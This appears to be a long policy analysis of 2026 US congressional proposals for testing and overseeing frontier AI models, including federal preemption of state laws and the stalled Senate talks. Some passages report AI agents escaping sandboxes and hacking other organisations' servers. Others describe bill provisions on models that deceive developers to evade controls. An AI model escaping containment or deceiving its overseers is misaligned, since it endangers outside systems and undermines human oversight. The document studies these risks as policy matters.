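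On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Two more members from each party joined them. The draft was an openly negotiated trade. It would require large developers to undergo outside audits and, in exchange, stop states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, while Trahan had favored stricter oversight.

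Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. It also listed a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data among those the draft would override. Other readers thought the draft's preemption clause would override much more state law. Bullock notes that no federal law uses the clause's phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no direct precedent. The draft's definition of development includes choosing what to train a model for and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Bullock concludes that the clause would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps Idaho's law on chatbots and children.

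That helps explain why the objections came from both parties. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that more than 200 Republican and Democratic state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the clause. Republicans in Texas and Idaho had state laws to defend, as Democrats in California did.

Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican representative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). He seems as concerned with who holds power as with AI. In September he also disagreed with Trump about the president's role and said Congress should take the lead on AI rules (Knox, *Chip Roy disagrees with Trump over how to manage future of AI*, 2026).

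House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the day it came out. Its co-chairs, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). The statement doesn't mention preemption, though people often count it as a vote against it. A few days later, Lieu complained that the draft left out too many issues and promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year (AM 860 The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*). Preemption was probably one reason for the rejection, since Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles most technology bills, had said when the commission was launched that Congress should learn from the states instead of imposing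 "blanket moratoriums" (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*). Party strategy was probably another, because Democratic leaders were preparing an AI agenda for the midterms and had little reason to share the issue with a Republican.

Safety groups show the division most clearly, because they wanted what the draft offered but objected to overriding state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the draft's audits and praised its attention to loss of control, but opposed it because of the preemption clause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group, which had campaigned to save the federal testing institute in 2025, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to accept preemption. Unions representing teachers and flight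 attendants gave the draft a "hard no".

Industry had the opposite complaint. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally liked the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". The White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Each side disliked the part of the bargain meant for the other. In July, a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, took up the audits and transparency reports on their own (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

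### One national market or fifty sets of protections

The best argument for preemption is that a state that regulates the training of frontier models regulates it for the entire country, because a developer trains one model at enormous cost and sells it everywhere. An essay in Lawfare argues that one state should not impose its policy experiments on people in the others. Voters in Ohio can't remove a California legislator whose law changes the AI they use. The courts may not help them either. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of them. A single national rule would therefore have to come from Congress.

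Obernolte and Trahan cited the need for uniformity as one reason for their draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The need isn't pressing now, because a company that can meet New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's. It would become pressing if one state required a license before release and another required a different test, or if two states had requirements that no single model could meet.

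Supporters also say that the federal government would do the job better, and Bullock makes this case well for audits. In Illinois the developer picks and pays its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of those who approve everything. Illinois doesn't have the staff to run such a system for companies based in California. This is a reason to pass a federal law, but only the argument for uniformity requires overriding state law. Congress could license auditors and leave every state law in place.

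One argument against overriding state law is that the state laws are already in force, while the federal law is only a draft. Carson describes state legislators as a backstop who acted for two decades while Congress stalled, and the history of the Kids Online Safety Act makes that hard to dispute. Because AI is changing quickly, a ceiling on state regulation written in 2026 would also have prevented states from responding to what models could do in 2028. Bullock considers the loss of those future laws worse than the loss of existing ones. He calls the federal half of the draft the best framework anyone had proposed, but he thought passing the draft unchanged would do more harm than good.

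The three-year limit was supposed to reassure people like him. It does so only partly, because the draft's transparency and audit duties would have expired along with the preemption. Congress might then have renewed both, neither, or only the preemption, and companies could have pointed to three years of national rules as normal.

The two sides could still narrow their differences. Bullock predicts that most safety advocates would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the three frontier laws with a federal law covering the same duties. This would leave the Texas and Idaho laws in place. It would not satisfy Roy or anyone who objects to federal power as such, and it would give the industry less than it has been asking for.

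Opponents of the clause ask why testing rules have to be traded for preemption. A coalition letter published as Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* says that Congress can pass the draft's worthwhile parts "on their own merits, whenever it likes". Congress has the legal power to do that, but many Republicans who would not vote for audits alone might vote for them if the bill also gave relief from state laws. Jung, who writes for the technology policy group TechFreedom, says that preemption can't pass without a bipartisan compromise. Some supporters of testing therefore accept preemption to get a federal testing law, while others think it would make the law not worth having.

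### A federal law that leaves room for the states

In late 2026 a bipartisan group tried to set federal safety requirements for frontier models without overriding stronger state laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a draft text on December 2 (Targeted News Service). Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

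Maloy gave slightly different reasons, saying that companies should show "they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use and that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states". As a conservative, she can support this version as a defense of Utah's right to govern itself, a few months after the White House opposed the state's frontier bill. Jacobs can support it because California might go further. The same clause gives each of them what she wants, and neither has to hope that a later Congress will change it.

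The industry would gain much less from a federal floor than from preemption, because companies would have to meet the new federal requirements and still follow any stricter state law. They therefore have little reason to lobby for the bill and some reason to lobby against it. Trump has also asked for one federal standard, which a floor would not provide. To get past a filibuster, the bill would need some Republican senators to vote for federal testing without preemption in return, and Maloy is so far the only Republican among its three authors.

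## What would the federal bills on frontier testing require?

Since September 2025, members of Congress have published six proposals for overseeing frontier models, counting different versions of the same bill separately. All six target the few companies that train the most capable systems, but they differ on who tests a model, what counts as a bad result, and whether anyone can then block its release. If none passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, the next Congress may start from these texts.

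### Hawley and Blumenthal put the government in charge of testing

The oldest of the six is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start a testing program for every AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The department runs the laboratories that maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so it already has secure facilities and staff with security clearances.

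Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over a model's code, training data and weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. The department would then test the model, partly by attacking its safeguards as a hostile user might, and send the developer a report. It would look for signs of loss of control and of use as a weapon by foreign adversaries. The bill's list of dangers also includes harm to civil liberties and to the labor market, so a Republican and a Democrat could each find a familiar worry in it.

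A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day it broke the law. But the bill sets no passing score, so a company that cooperated fully could release its model even if the model did badly on every test. Congress would decide later what to do about bad results. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the tests. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

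The bill would require the department to develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. It is surprising that a conservative Republican would put his name to that idea, although the bill would not commit anyone to choosing any of the options.

### The June draft relies on auditors

Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act draft left the testing to companies and had private auditors check it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish and follow a safety framework covering both the models they sell and those they use only internally. With each new frontier model, they would also publish a report on the model's intended use, its risks and what the company had done about them. They would have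 15 days to tell CAISI about a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

CAISI would license the auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, as California does. An auditor would check whether a company followed its framework, which is fairly straightforward because the framework lists what the company promised. The auditor would also judge whether the framework is good enough, which is much harder because it requires a view on how much risk is acceptable.

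The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the draft required companies to disclose what they did about catastrophic risks but did not require the government's approval. A bad audit would therefore not have stopped a release. A company that broke the rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day and a court order to comply.

The draft would have put CAISI into law for the first time and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, about ten times the AI Safety Institute's initial funding. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the center would have moved out of NIST and taken on some of the work of a regulator. All of the CAISI provisions would have expired after three years, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

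The draft also let state attorneys general receive the companies' confidential reports and take part in enforcement. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". It might also reassure voters who distrust a regulator run by the other party, because an attorney general from their own party could still sue if the administration ignored a violation.

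The 269-page draft included provisions unrelated to testing. Employers would have had to say when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, which unions might like. The Commerce Department would have had to study whether the government pushes AI companies to restrict speech, a common Republican complaint. Employees fired for reporting violations could have gotten their jobs back with double back pay. These provisions gave more members a reason to support the draft, but also gave them more to dislike. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

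### The July bill adds an emergency power

On July 23, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The same three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, with Trahan, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. The bill dropped the draft's sections on workers and free speech, along with its protection for employees. It still overrode state law, but only on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and the override no longer had an expiry date.

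The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. To enter a tier, a company has to reach both of the amounts below over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Public report with each release, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
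| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

The lowest tier includes anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a well-funded company with no customers would still have to report. The highest tier probably contains about five companies. Officials could raise all these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That could become a problem because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold.

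The July bill shortened the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. Developers would have to report stolen weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. A model that escaped from its test environment would probably have to be reported even if it did no damage, but the bill does not define loss of control, so a company might argue otherwise.

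For the largest developers, a licensed auditor would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill treats the risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an auditor expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will cause $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure the probability of such an event precisely before one has happened, so two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

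The sponsors let auditors, and the new Commerce Department official who would license them, judge whether a model passes. This avoided the kind of argument over a pass mark that defeated Idaho's bias test. The official could revoke an auditor's license if the auditor approved a model that turned out to be too dangerous, unless the auditor had given adequate warnings that the company ignored.

The June draft included no way to stop a model. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful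 human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order of up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. It would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case and would bear the burden of proof. A final order could then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the danger was imminent. Without a renewal, the two orders could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

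The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies some protection from improvised interventions and Democrats who distrust Trump a limit on what he could do. It is less clear whether the clause would stop an action like the Commerce Department's against Anthropic in June 2026, since officials justified that on national security grounds.

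An emergency order is a legal power, while the "kill switch" in Lieu and Moran's proposal is a technical one. A company would need a reliable way to shut off every copy of its model to fully obey an order, and without an order it would decide for itself when to use the switch. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October 2026 that he favored a switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

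Enforcement of the July bill might have been weaker than its penalties suggest. The bill created an Under Secretary for AI Security to run the system, but provided no budget beyond registration fees from large developers. State attorneys general could still sue, as in the June draft. But if the federal Attorney General sued a company first, states could not sue over the same violation until that case ended. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and let it drag on.

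This table compares the first three proposals.

| | S. 2938 | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Republican, one Democrat | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Three Republicans, three Democrats |
| Developers covered | Those above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Those above 10^26 operations, in three tiers |
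| Who tests | Department of Energy | Developers, with licensed auditors checking | Developers, with outside auditors checking |
| Disclosure | Code, data and weights to the government on request | Public frameworks and release reports | Public frameworks and release reports |
| Power to block a release | If the developer won't take part | No approval needed | Temporary, in an emergency |
| Fines | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
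| Duration | Seven years unless renewed | Three years for the main frontier provisions | No end date |

### The December proposals go further

Three newer proposals were available by early December 2026: the SAFE AI Act draft, a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

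| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | The model meets federal safety standards | The government approves the model | No binding federal standard, but the government can block a dangerous model |
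| Lead sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test a model before the developer used it internally and before its release. Testing before internal use would close a large gap, because companies often use their best models for months before selling them, and several of the incidents in the summer of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests. Developers would also have to publish more about their models and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. A developer would be liable if its model did something the developer never intended and harmed an outsider. Depending on how the final text defined liability, such a rule might have let Hugging Face recover its losses from the attack on it without showing that OpenAI was careless.

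The draft would also let CAISI control how fast companies develop AI. The center could limit growth in a model's capabilities or in development inputs such as computing power. It could also require a set amount of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. None of the other proposals would do this.

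Hashim and colleagues, who clearly want stronger regulation, call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. That judgment is reasonable, but it depends on what "strongest" means. The MONITOR Act requires approval before any release, so a regulator could keep a model off the market by not deciding. For a company in a hurry, that may be a heavier burden than having government staff in its offices.

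They also say that Schiff's licensing system would "in effect" write the Trump administration's current approach into law. This is only partly right, because the administration's reviews are voluntary on paper, and a bill that made approval compulsory would change the rule that matters most to a developer.

### One release under six proposals

A hypothetical company, Larch, shows how much these differences matter. It earned $2 billion last year and $3.4 billion over the past three years, during which it spent $6 billion developing AI. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in most of these laws, and plans to sell the model to the public. Suppose first that every part of each proposal is in force and that Larch's model counts as a frontier model under all of them.

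Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the amount of computation alone brings Larch into the program. Larch must give the Department of Energy whatever it asks for, including the weights, and wait for the tests. It may then release the model regardless of the results. If Larch skipped the program and sold the model for 30 days, it would owe at least $30 million, or 1.5 percent of last year's revenue. A company with a very profitable model might decide to pay, unless the court ordered it to stop.

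The June draft treats Larch as a large developer because its revenue is above $500 million. A licensed auditor checks whether Larch has followed its safety framework and whether the framework is adequate. If the auditor thinks the framework is inadequate, CAISI learns of this, but Larch can still publish its report and release the model the same day.

The July bill puts Larch in the middle tier, since it has passed the thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending but not those of $5 billion and $10 billion. Larch would still need an audit every year, but the auditor wouldn't need a license and would only check whether Larch had kept the promises in its framework. Federal regulations would set minimum contents for the framework, but no outside auditor would have to judge whether it was good enough for Larch's particular models. So although the July bill was tougher than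 the June draft in most ways, it was more lenient toward a company of this size. Larch would also choose and pay the auditor itself, which is the weakness Bullock sees in the Illinois law.

Larch might not stay in the middle tier for long. Its revenue over the three years was $0.4 billion, $1 billion and $2 billion. Next year the first of those years drops out of the total, so revenue of $3 billion would bring the three-year total to $6 billion. Larch would then be a very large developer if its spending over the same period also reached $10 billion.

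Suppose that a week before the release, the model breaks out of its test environment and gets into another company's network, where it does little damage. Under the June draft, Larch has 15 days to report this, so the government might not hear about it until eight days after the model has gone on sale. Under the July bill, Larch has 72 hours, so officials would hear at least four days before the release. They still might not be able to stop the release, because the Secretary can't issue a final order without finding that the model is about to kill dozens of people or cause $1 billion in losses, and a break-in that did little damage doesn't by itself show that.

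Trahan's revised bill would have an independent organization evaluate the model and would let the government block it as dangerous, but Larch would not have to meet a fixed federal standard. Schiff's bill would require Larch to get approval before the release. Officials could withhold approval while they investigated the break-in, without having to prove that a catastrophe was near.

The SAFE AI Act would have applied to Larch earliest, because government evaluators would have tested the model before Larch's own staff could use it. They might have noticed that it tended to break out of its environment. They would have compared the model with federal standards, and the Secretary could have blocked its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Larch would also have been liable to the company whose network the model entered.

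These results change if the release comes soon after the law passes. Suppose each proposal became law on March 1, 2027, and Larch planned its release for December 1. Hawley and Blumenthal's program would be due by May 30, early enough to test the model. The July bill's rule on release reports and its emergency power would apply immediately, but Larch's framework and first audit would not be due until March 1, 2028, three months after the release.

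Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, on September 1, 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders, but Larch would have no government evaluators and no standards to meet. The act is the most ambitious of the proposals, but because of this delay it would do less about a release in 2027 than the bill Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in 2025. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could shorten the wait by having existing CAISI staff start with a few companies.

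The delay could have a political advantage. The main duties would begin less than five months before the next president takes office in January 2029, so members of Congress would be writing rules for an administration whose party they did not know. Members of either party who feared a regulator from the other would have reason to ask for clear standards and a fair hearing.

### Which Republicans stayed, and for what

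Even before the SAFE AI Act came out, these proposals contradicted the claim that only weak tools can win support from both parties. Hawley sponsored a bill that would force companies to give the government their model weights. Three House Republicans sponsored the July bill, under which a cabinet secretary could shut down a model and an executive who defied the order could go to prison. A pseudo-consensus should break down over enforceable duties like these.

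A more modest claim is that Republican support falls as the tools get stronger, and the sponsor counts seem to fit it at first. The June draft and the July bill each had three Republican sponsors, while the three December proposals have one in total. Obernolte, who led the July bill, is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revision, although Trahan has said the two are still talking.

But the stronger tools probably don't explain Obernolte's absence, because in July he was already willing to let the government stop a model. The revision also drops the July bill's preemption of state laws. The lawmakers' summary of the July bill, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), listed avoiding a patchwork of state regulations as one purpose of its national standards. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so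 it gives up much of what he had been asking for.

The midterm elections also strengthened Trahan's bargaining position. In July, she was in the minority and needed a Republican to get a hearing for her ideas. From January, her party will control the House and its committees, and Obernolte will have less to offer her. Some Democrats were already wary of the July bill before the election. According to Hashim and Irwin, the party feared in October that Republicans might use the lame-duck session to push through a bill of their choosing, possibly the FRONTIER Act. Trahan therefore had reasons to revise the bill that had little to do with whether Republicans would accept stronger testing.

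Maloy's sponsorship of the SAFE AI Act suggests that Republicans don't all want the same thing in return for supporting federal testing. Obernolte accepted audits and an emergency power in a bill that gave companies one national rule, while Maloy accepts government evaluators and federal standards in a bill that lets Utah set stricter ones. No proposal can fully satisfy both, so a sponsor can't count on one bill to win both Obernolte's Republican allies and Maloy's. Some sponsors of the July bill might join a bill that set only minimum standards, but they haven't yet.

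The support of one Republican, Maloy, is also limited evidence of agreement between the parties. The SAFE AI Act is still only a discussion draft. In the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs, Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice and working with the committees that would handle the bill. Jacobs talked about penalties and stopping dangerous models, while Maloy talked about clear rules and "an outside set of eyes", which could also describe a much milder bill. Maloy may support the tougher provisions too, but her statement doesn't mention them. Hashim and colleagues caution that one Republican backer doesn't mean the bill will pass.

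Other Republicans have shown some support for safeguards without backing a full testing law. Guthrie's kill switch is one example. Moran argued in an essay for Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move quickly. Franklin defended the July bill by arguing that it covered only a handful of companies. These positions leave room for a strict rule on a few developers, as long as the rule's supporters can show that it won't extend to ordinary businesses.

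A committee markup in 2027 would provide better evidence of Republican support than the list of sponsors. If a member moved to strike the Secretary's power to block a model while leaving the disclosure rules in place, Republicans would have to vote on the power itself. A vote on another amendment, to restore preemption of state law, would show how many of the remaining objections were about state law. Republicans who voted to keep the power after losing the vote on preemption would be willing to support strong federal testing without getting a national rule in return.

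## Why did the Senate talks of autumn 2026 stall, and what followed?

In the fall of 2026, three senators were negotiating a private draft of the AI bill with the most powerful backers. They were John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had the sort of crisis that had helped the parties pass infrastructure and gun laws a few years earlier, but the talks had stopped by the end of September.

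### Escaped agents and public warnings

In July, a team of autonomous agents OpenAI had developed broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep software away from outside systems, and hacked Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic reported that its own agents had also left their test environments and gained access to other organizations' systems. Lawmakers were still citing both incidents in November, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026).

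In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave public warnings about AI. One of them, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, said that people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that Congress needed to act before it adjourned and should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection".

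People with knowledge of the negotiations said the resignation was a large part of the reason for the Senate bill, LaCasse reported. But the crisis seems mostly to have revived an earlier bill. Aides told Roll Call that the Senate bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Before the warnings, Cruz had also been considering a markup of AI bills on July 29, according to IAPP.

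Cruz's position had changed more. Axios (2024) reported that in 2024 he helped keep several AI bills out of must-pass legislation, including one to write the AI Safety Institute into law, because he saw them as an extension of Biden's approach. Two years later he was negotiating a safety bill with a Democrat. The incidents may have persuaded him, but he had also become the committee's chairman under a Republican president, so a new law would no longer have looked like Biden's.

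### A draft that could block a model

On September 10, Gold's sources called the senators' bill the only one with a chance before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, Reuters published some of its terms, which Stan (2026) summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

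This was a fairly strong proposal for a majority leader to be working on. Its duty of care resembled the one in the Kids Online Safety Act, which nearly the whole Senate had supported.

Cruz said the bill was meant to deal with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". In the July incidents, however, agents had gotten out of control and broken into computers. He may have thought that other Republicans would find weapons a better reason to regulate, but a law that covered only weapons might not have applied to the incidents that had made Congress pay attention.

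Some Democrats wanted much more than the draft offered. Representative Ro Khanna of California proposed certifying new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, mattered more for the bill, and she was not part of the talks. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that she voiced her concerns on X on September 9. On September 15 she told the Senate that the country needed strong federal standards and independent testing, and she opposed overriding state law if the federal standard was too weak.

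### The letter of September 16

The next day, 20 organizations and five individuals made three main requests in a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government to set binding safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, independent evaluations and audits to be mandatory, and federal law to be a floor that states could exceed.

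The signatories included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports, the progressive group Demand Progress Action, and the Institute for Family Studies, the think tank that had surveyed voters in Republican-leaning states. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual. They all endorsed the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". A consumer organization and a family policy think tank probably would not have endorsed that statement a few years earlier.

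The groups that signed the letter work on a wide range of subjects but are less varied in their politics. The list leans toward safety, consumer and progressive groups, and the Institute for Family Studies is the most recognizably conservative name on it. The letter therefore shows that people with quite different starting points can support strong safeguards, but not that many conservative organizations did. The signatories also asked for things that the draft did not contain. To satisfy the coalition, a senator would have had to drop preemption, which was probably what some Republicans wanted most from a federal law.

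### What the negotiators said went wrong

In a September 23 interview, Thune said Democrats had two main objections to the bill (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). The bill let companies choose whether to have their models tested before release, but Democrats wanted to require testing. Cantwell also wanted the Commerce Department to have rulemaking authority, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power.

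Rulemaking authority lets an agency write binding details that Congress has left open. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The Commerce Department could use this authority to decide which tests count and what result is too dangerous, then revise both as models improve. Without it, Congress would have to put the details in the law and amend them later, or leave them to the companies. Thune's worry is a bit surprising because his own party ran the executive branch, but the next president would also inherit the authority.

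The dispute over testing affected the rest of the draft, because a power to block unsafe models is much less useful if a company can decline the test that would show its model is unsafe. The bill's requirement that companies report serious risks would have given officials some information, but that information would have come from the developer.

Klobuchar's account matches Thune's. In a statement quoted by Stan, she said that any deal had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Because a Republican and a Democrat in the same negotiation both named this obstacle, it was probably a real one. Thune did not list preemption among the main objections, although the draft included it. For Cantwell, at least, preemption was connected to the testing dispute, since a stronger federal standard would have given her less reason to defend state laws.

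On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. A week later, Cantwell released her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

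### Was it Anthropic, or the calendar?

People outside the talks had other explanations, the simplest being a lack of time. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, and the Senate had only until the end of the month. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to get around the schedule by asking for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. A single objection defeats such a request. Kennedy said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that by September 28, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a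 fairly weak one on electricity costs.

In October, the news outlet Punchbowl reported another explanation from unnamed sources. The three senators had been close to proposing a bill, they said, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. According to Newsquawk's summary, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, which would let the department keep seeking orders to stop a company from doing something.

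Anthropic had also been showing congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Some safety advocates were "viscerally angry", and the company promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

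Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could have prevented Congress from passing a stronger law later. The FRONTIER Act of July used nearly the same threshold for blocking a model, so the threshold can't be the only reason Hashim considers the draft weaker. Hashim also thinks the draft might have made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was.

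Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft only put the company's existing policy proposals into legal language. He said it left out newer ideas, such as Dario Amodei's on pacing AI development, because the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it wants, so it should expect people to judge the company by the bill's text.

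The Anthropic explanation deserves some caution, because on September 29 Cruz had already blamed a lack of agreement between the parties, and a senator's office may find it more comfortable to blame a company than a colleague. Both accounts could still be true if the senators made progress in October and then ran into the company's objections. Anthropic's objection to a standing power for the Commerce Department was also close to Thune's. Since Anthropic has no vote in the Senate, its objection would have mattered mainly if some negotiators already had doubts.

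### The case for leaving it to the companies

While the senators negotiated, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that no law was needed. On September 13 he warned Congress not to "smother American innovation", and two days later he said the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated. He said AI companies could regulate themselves and could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium on development would lose the country its "edge to China".

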